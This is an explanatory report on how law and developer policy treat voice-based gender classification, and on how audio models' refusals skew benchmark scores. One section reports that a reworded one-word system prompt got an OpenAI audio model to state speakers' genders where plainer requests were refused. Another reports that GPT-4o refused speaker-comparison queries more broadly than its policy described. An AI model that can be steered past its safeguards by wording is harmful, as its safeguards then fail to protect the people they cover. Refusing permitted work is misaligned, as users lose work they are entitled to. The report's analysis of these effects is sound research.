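Software that classifies speakers by gender is a biometric categorisation system under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 3 defines this as an AI system for assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data, and the Act's preamble lists sex first among its examples of categories. Biometric data means personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The EU's data protection law has almost the same definition but adds that the data must allow unique identification. The AI Act omits that condition, so a classifier can fall under the Act without identifying anyone. This is not certain, because the preamble says the term should be interpreted in the light of the older law.

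The definition excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A translation app's feature for inferring whether to use masculine or feminine forms might be excluded, but if the app also lets speakers choose the form, the company would struggle to show that the inference is necessary. The definition also depends on the system's purpose. An audio language model that writes "she" in a meeting summary has assigned a gender, but its purpose is not to sort people, so it probably falls outside the definition unless a company uses it to do so.

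Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans biometric categorisation that infers a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender, sex and gender identity are not on the list. The article therefore bans a program that guesses from a man's voice whether he is gay, but not one that labels callers male or female. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired datasets, so researchers can still sort recordings by race to check a speech recogniser for unequal error rates.

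### High-risk duties and the duty to inform

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including biometric categorisation "according to sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". It is unclear whether gender counts. Sex is a protected characteristic in EU equality law, which suggests it does. But the preamble ties this entry to the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the data protection law, which omits sex and gender. A preamble guides interpretation but cannot override the Act's articles and annexes, so a cautious developer would assume a gender classifier is high-risk.

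The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitably representative data, keep records and allow for human oversight. It must also declare the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Most of the gender classifiers described earlier come with a single overall score, which would probably not meet this requirement.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them.

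| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in Article 5(1)(g) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people, Article 50(3) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including biometric categorisation | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it by the time they first encounter it. This applies whether or not the system is high-risk, so a call centre in the EU that filters calls by the speaker's gender already has to inform its callers. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt, and a bank might try to invoke this exception for a fraud check. The Act does not apply to systems built and used solely for scientific research, which include many of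 the classifiers in academic papers.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a recording as personal data if someone can link it to an identifiable speaker. Article 9 restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely, such as a voice embedding that a bank uses to recognise a customer. Article 9 does not cover a gender label, but the label is still personal data when attached to a customer's record, so the company needs a legal basis for creating it and must tell the customer.

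In *Mousse* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online. The court found that personalising messages did not make this information indispensable, since the company could use a neutral greeting. A company that inferred a customer's gender from their voice to choose a greeting, without asking them, would face the same objection.

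In *Deldits*, the court held that a Hungarian authority had to correct a trans man's gender in its refugee register and could not demand proof of surgery. A woman whom a company's software had recorded as male could rely on the same right of correction. The court judges accuracy by the purpose of the data, so the company might reply that its label only describes how her voice sounds. That defence would fail if the company also used the label to decide how to address her.

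### Voiceprint laws in the United States

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known American law on voiceprints, partly because individuals can sue under it. A company must give written notice and get a written release before collecting a voiceprint. Damages are at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment stopped people from claiming damages separately for each repeated scan.

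The Illinois law doesn't define "voiceprint", so courts have had to decide how closely a measurement must be tied to identity. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law doesn't cover face measurements that cannot identify anyone. By that reasoning, a program that measures a caller's pitch, outputs "female" and deletes the measurements has not collected a voiceprint.

In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer alleged that the company's drive-through ordering software measured vocal features such as pitch and volume and extracted details including age, gender and accent. A federal judge in Illinois let the claim go ahead. The ruling established only that the allegations were plausible, so whether estimating gender alone can break the law remains unsettled.

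A classifier's design could affect its legal risk. *AfriSpeech Gender-ID*, for example, uses embeddings from a speaker verification model, which is designed to tell people apart. A company using it would create something close to a voiceprint even if it wanted only the gender label. A pitch threshold carries much less risk because thousands of people share the same average pitch.

Texas and Washington also regulate voiceprints. Washington's 2017 law covers only data used to identify a specific individual. Texas requires notice and consent, but since January 2026 it has exempted AI development and training unless someone uses the system to identify a particular person. Neither law is likely to cover classifying a voice without identifying the speaker.

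General privacy laws can apply where voiceprint laws do not. California's consumer privacy law treats gender as personal information, including when a company infers it. Oregon, Delaware, New Jersey and Maryland classify a person's status as transgender or non-binary as sensitive data. A bank's note that a customer's voice did not match her recorded gender could therefore be sensitive data in those states if it revealed that she was trans. But many state privacy laws exempt banks or their financial data, so the same note might be easier to challenge at a shop.

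### What developers tell their models to infer

The clearest published policy on inferring traits from a voice is in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a model that could listen and speak. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for "ungrounded inference", which means inferring something the audio alone could not establish, such as race, occupation, intelligence or gender identity. It trained the model to hedge on "sensitive trait attribution", which means inferring something the audio plausibly could establish, such as accent or nationality. For example, the model would say that a speaker sounds as if they have a British accent.

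The policy lists gender identity but not whether a voice sounds male or female, a question that would fit better in the category for hedged answers. Keyes and other critics similarly distinguish a person's gender from how others perceive it. A model trained on this policy might reasonably refuse to answer "What is this person's gender?" but still answer the question "Does this voice sound like a man's or a woman's?"

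OpenAI tested an early version of GPT-4o and the released one on requests the model should refuse, such as guessing someone's intelligence, and requests it should answer safely, such as describing an accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. These figures combine both kinds of request, so the remaining 16% could be improper guesses or unnecessary refusals.

A separate rule barred the model from identifying people by voice. The released version refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, but complied with only 83% of those it should have answered, such as naming the source of a famous quotation.

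Later policies put more of the responsibility on customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid classifying individuals by their biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 is narrower and forbids using biometrics without legally required consent. Neither policy mentions gender. Such rules are hard to enforce for open models, which anyone can download and run privately. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Omni had the best gender score of 15 models in the Southeast Asian benchmark by Liao and colleagues, with a macro-F1 of 95.8.

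### The same question in different words

Most researchers who asked GPT-4o directly for a speaker's gender got a refusal. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that the model almost always refused to classify age and gender, though it still identified languages. In *The Model Hears You* (2025), GPT-4o refused every request to identify the gender of a student accused of breaking a dress code or of a rock climber. The requests used 43 synthetic voices and three plainly worded prompts.

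Models also refused some requests in Google's 2026 evaluation, *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, and in the bias study by Holtermann and colleagues. But OpenAI's gpt-audio nearly always answered in *Voice or Stereotype?*

| Study | Request | Response from OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| *The Model Hears You* | Identify the gender of the student or climber | Refused every time |
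| Holtermann and colleagues | Infer the speaker's gender, in three wordings | Consistently declined |
| *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* | Choose the best label from a list, or reply that none fits | Refused, stating that it could not classify speakers |
| Liao and colleagues | Identify or guess the speaker's gender, "Male or Female" | Mixed, with a macro-F1 of 59.4 |
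| *Voice or Stereotype?* | Say one word for whether the speaker "sounds like a man or a woman" | Usable answer for 169 of 180 clips |

The one-word prompt differs from the others in three ways. It asks how the speaker sounds, which fits OpenAI's category for hedged answers better than asking the speaker's gender does. It tells the model to say only "male" or "female", which rules out a hedge or an explanation. The researchers also gave it as a system prompt, instructions that a developer sets before a conversation and that models tend to follow more closely than a user's request.

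The model may also have changed. Holtermann and colleagues used a preview version, gpt-4o-audio-preview, while the September 2026 study lists its model as "gpt-audio (GPT-4o-audio)". None of these studies tested both wordings on the same version, so the effect of the prompt is uncertain. Wording probably matters, though, because GPT-4o Audio almost always stated a gender in the tests for *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, where the prompt asked it to compare two speakers.

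In the one-word test, 11 clips had no usable answer because the researchers excluded any reply that contained both gender words or neither. They do not report how many of these replies were refusals.

Some refusals in the Google evaluation may have had little to do with privacy. GPT-4o's audio models also refused to classify everyday sounds, on the grounds that they lacked the ability. The smaller version sometimes refused to transcribe speech, or answered a question in the recording instead. The researchers had refined their prompt template by testing it on Google's Gemini 3, which may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

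### GPT-4o's 14.49 on speaker recognition

Liao and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if two clips, joined with a beep between them, came from the same person. GPT-4o refused 89.5% of these queries and answered the rest correctly, yet the paper reports its accuracy as 14.49%.

That figure is really the average of eight macro-F1 scores, one for each dataset, which range from 1.96 to 27.99. Plain accuracy, with refusals counted as errors, would be 10.5%. Macro-F1 is higher if refusals count only as missed answers. Every answer the model gave was right, so its precision is 1. If those answers were spread evenly over matching and non-matching pairs, its recall is 0.105, which gives

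F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.105 / (1 + 0.105) = 0.19

A scoring program could also treat refusals as a third label with an F1 of zero, which would lower the average to 0.127. The published 14.49 (0.1449 on the same scale) lies between the two-label and three-label averages. Calculating backwards from the eight scores gives an answer rate for GPT-4o of 8–9% with the two-label method and 13–15% with the three-label method. Neither matches the reported 10.5%, so the refusal rate may come from a slightly different set of queries. Either way, refusals explain nearly all of the low score.

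GPT-4o made no mistakes on the remaining queries in the Southeast Asian test, but it may have answered only when the pair was easy. By contrast, GPT-4o Audio made many mistakes when it compared the VoxCeleb pairs described earlier. Liao and colleagues attribute the refusals to a safety policy against identifying speakers. If so, the model applied the policy more broadly than OpenAI described it, because deciding whether two clips come from the same speaker does not reveal who is speaking.

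### How the treatment of refusals changes a ranking

Let *c* be the share of queries a model answers and *s* its accuracy on those. Counting refusals as errors gives a score of *c* × *s*, and leaving them out gives *s*. On a question with two equally common answers, an evaluator could replace each refusal with a coin toss, which gives *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*)/2. The table shows all three scores for GPT-4o on speaker recognition and for a model that answers everything and is right 58% of the time.

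| Treatment of refusals | GPT-4o (%) | Model that always answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors | 10.5 | 58 |
| Dropped | 100 | 58 |
| Replaced by coin tosses | 55.3 | 58 |

Among the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best published score, 58.01, and GPT-4o had the worst, 14.49. Excluding refusals would move GPT-4o from last place to first. Neither ranking compares ability fairly, because GPT-4o refused some queries. A fairer comparison would score both models on only the pairs that GPT-4o answered, though it would reveal little about their ability on the rest.

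The gender scores also fail to separate refusals from mistakes. GPT-4o's macro-F1 of 59.4 put it seventh of the 15 models. A model that refused 58% of the clips and was right on all the others would get the same score, as could one that answered everything and made many mistakes. Google's researchers marked the gender task as a "fail" for OpenAI's smaller model, and Holtermann and colleagues left GPT-4o Audio out of their comparison of gender accuracy. Someone reading all three papers could conclude that OpenAI's models were mediocre, incapable or untested.

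*AudioTrust* (2025), a benchmark of trustworthiness, treats guessing a speaker's age without consent as a privacy violation and rates refusals from 1 to 5. A clear refusal that mentions privacy earns 4 points, while a technical excuse earns 3. Models that lead an accuracy benchmark would do badly on this one because they answer. The rule also penalises a model for answering a user who asks about her own voice, as someone in voice training might.

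A benchmark can avoid choosing between these views by recording refusals and errors separately. In *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), a test of what audio models reveal about speakers, a judge model marks whether each reply is a refusal and whether it is correct. Readers can then calculate whichever score suits their purpose.

The two marks are most useful when broken down by speaker group, because refusals can depend on the speaker's voice. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 human voices and three of its own synthetic ones, and found no difference in how consistently it refused unsafe requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, found differences in newer models from other companies. With the same words and background sounds, Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1% and 41.7%. Qwen3-Omni's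 refusal rate was also 5.3 points lower for a happy tone than for a neutral one.

A gender classification test can hide a gap when the model refuses one gender more often. Suppose a model answers every clip of a man and is right on 95% of them, but answers only 70% of the clips of women and is right on 99% of those. Excluding refusals makes the model look 4 points more accurate for women, but counting them as errors gives it 69.3% accuracy on clips of women and 95% on clips of men.
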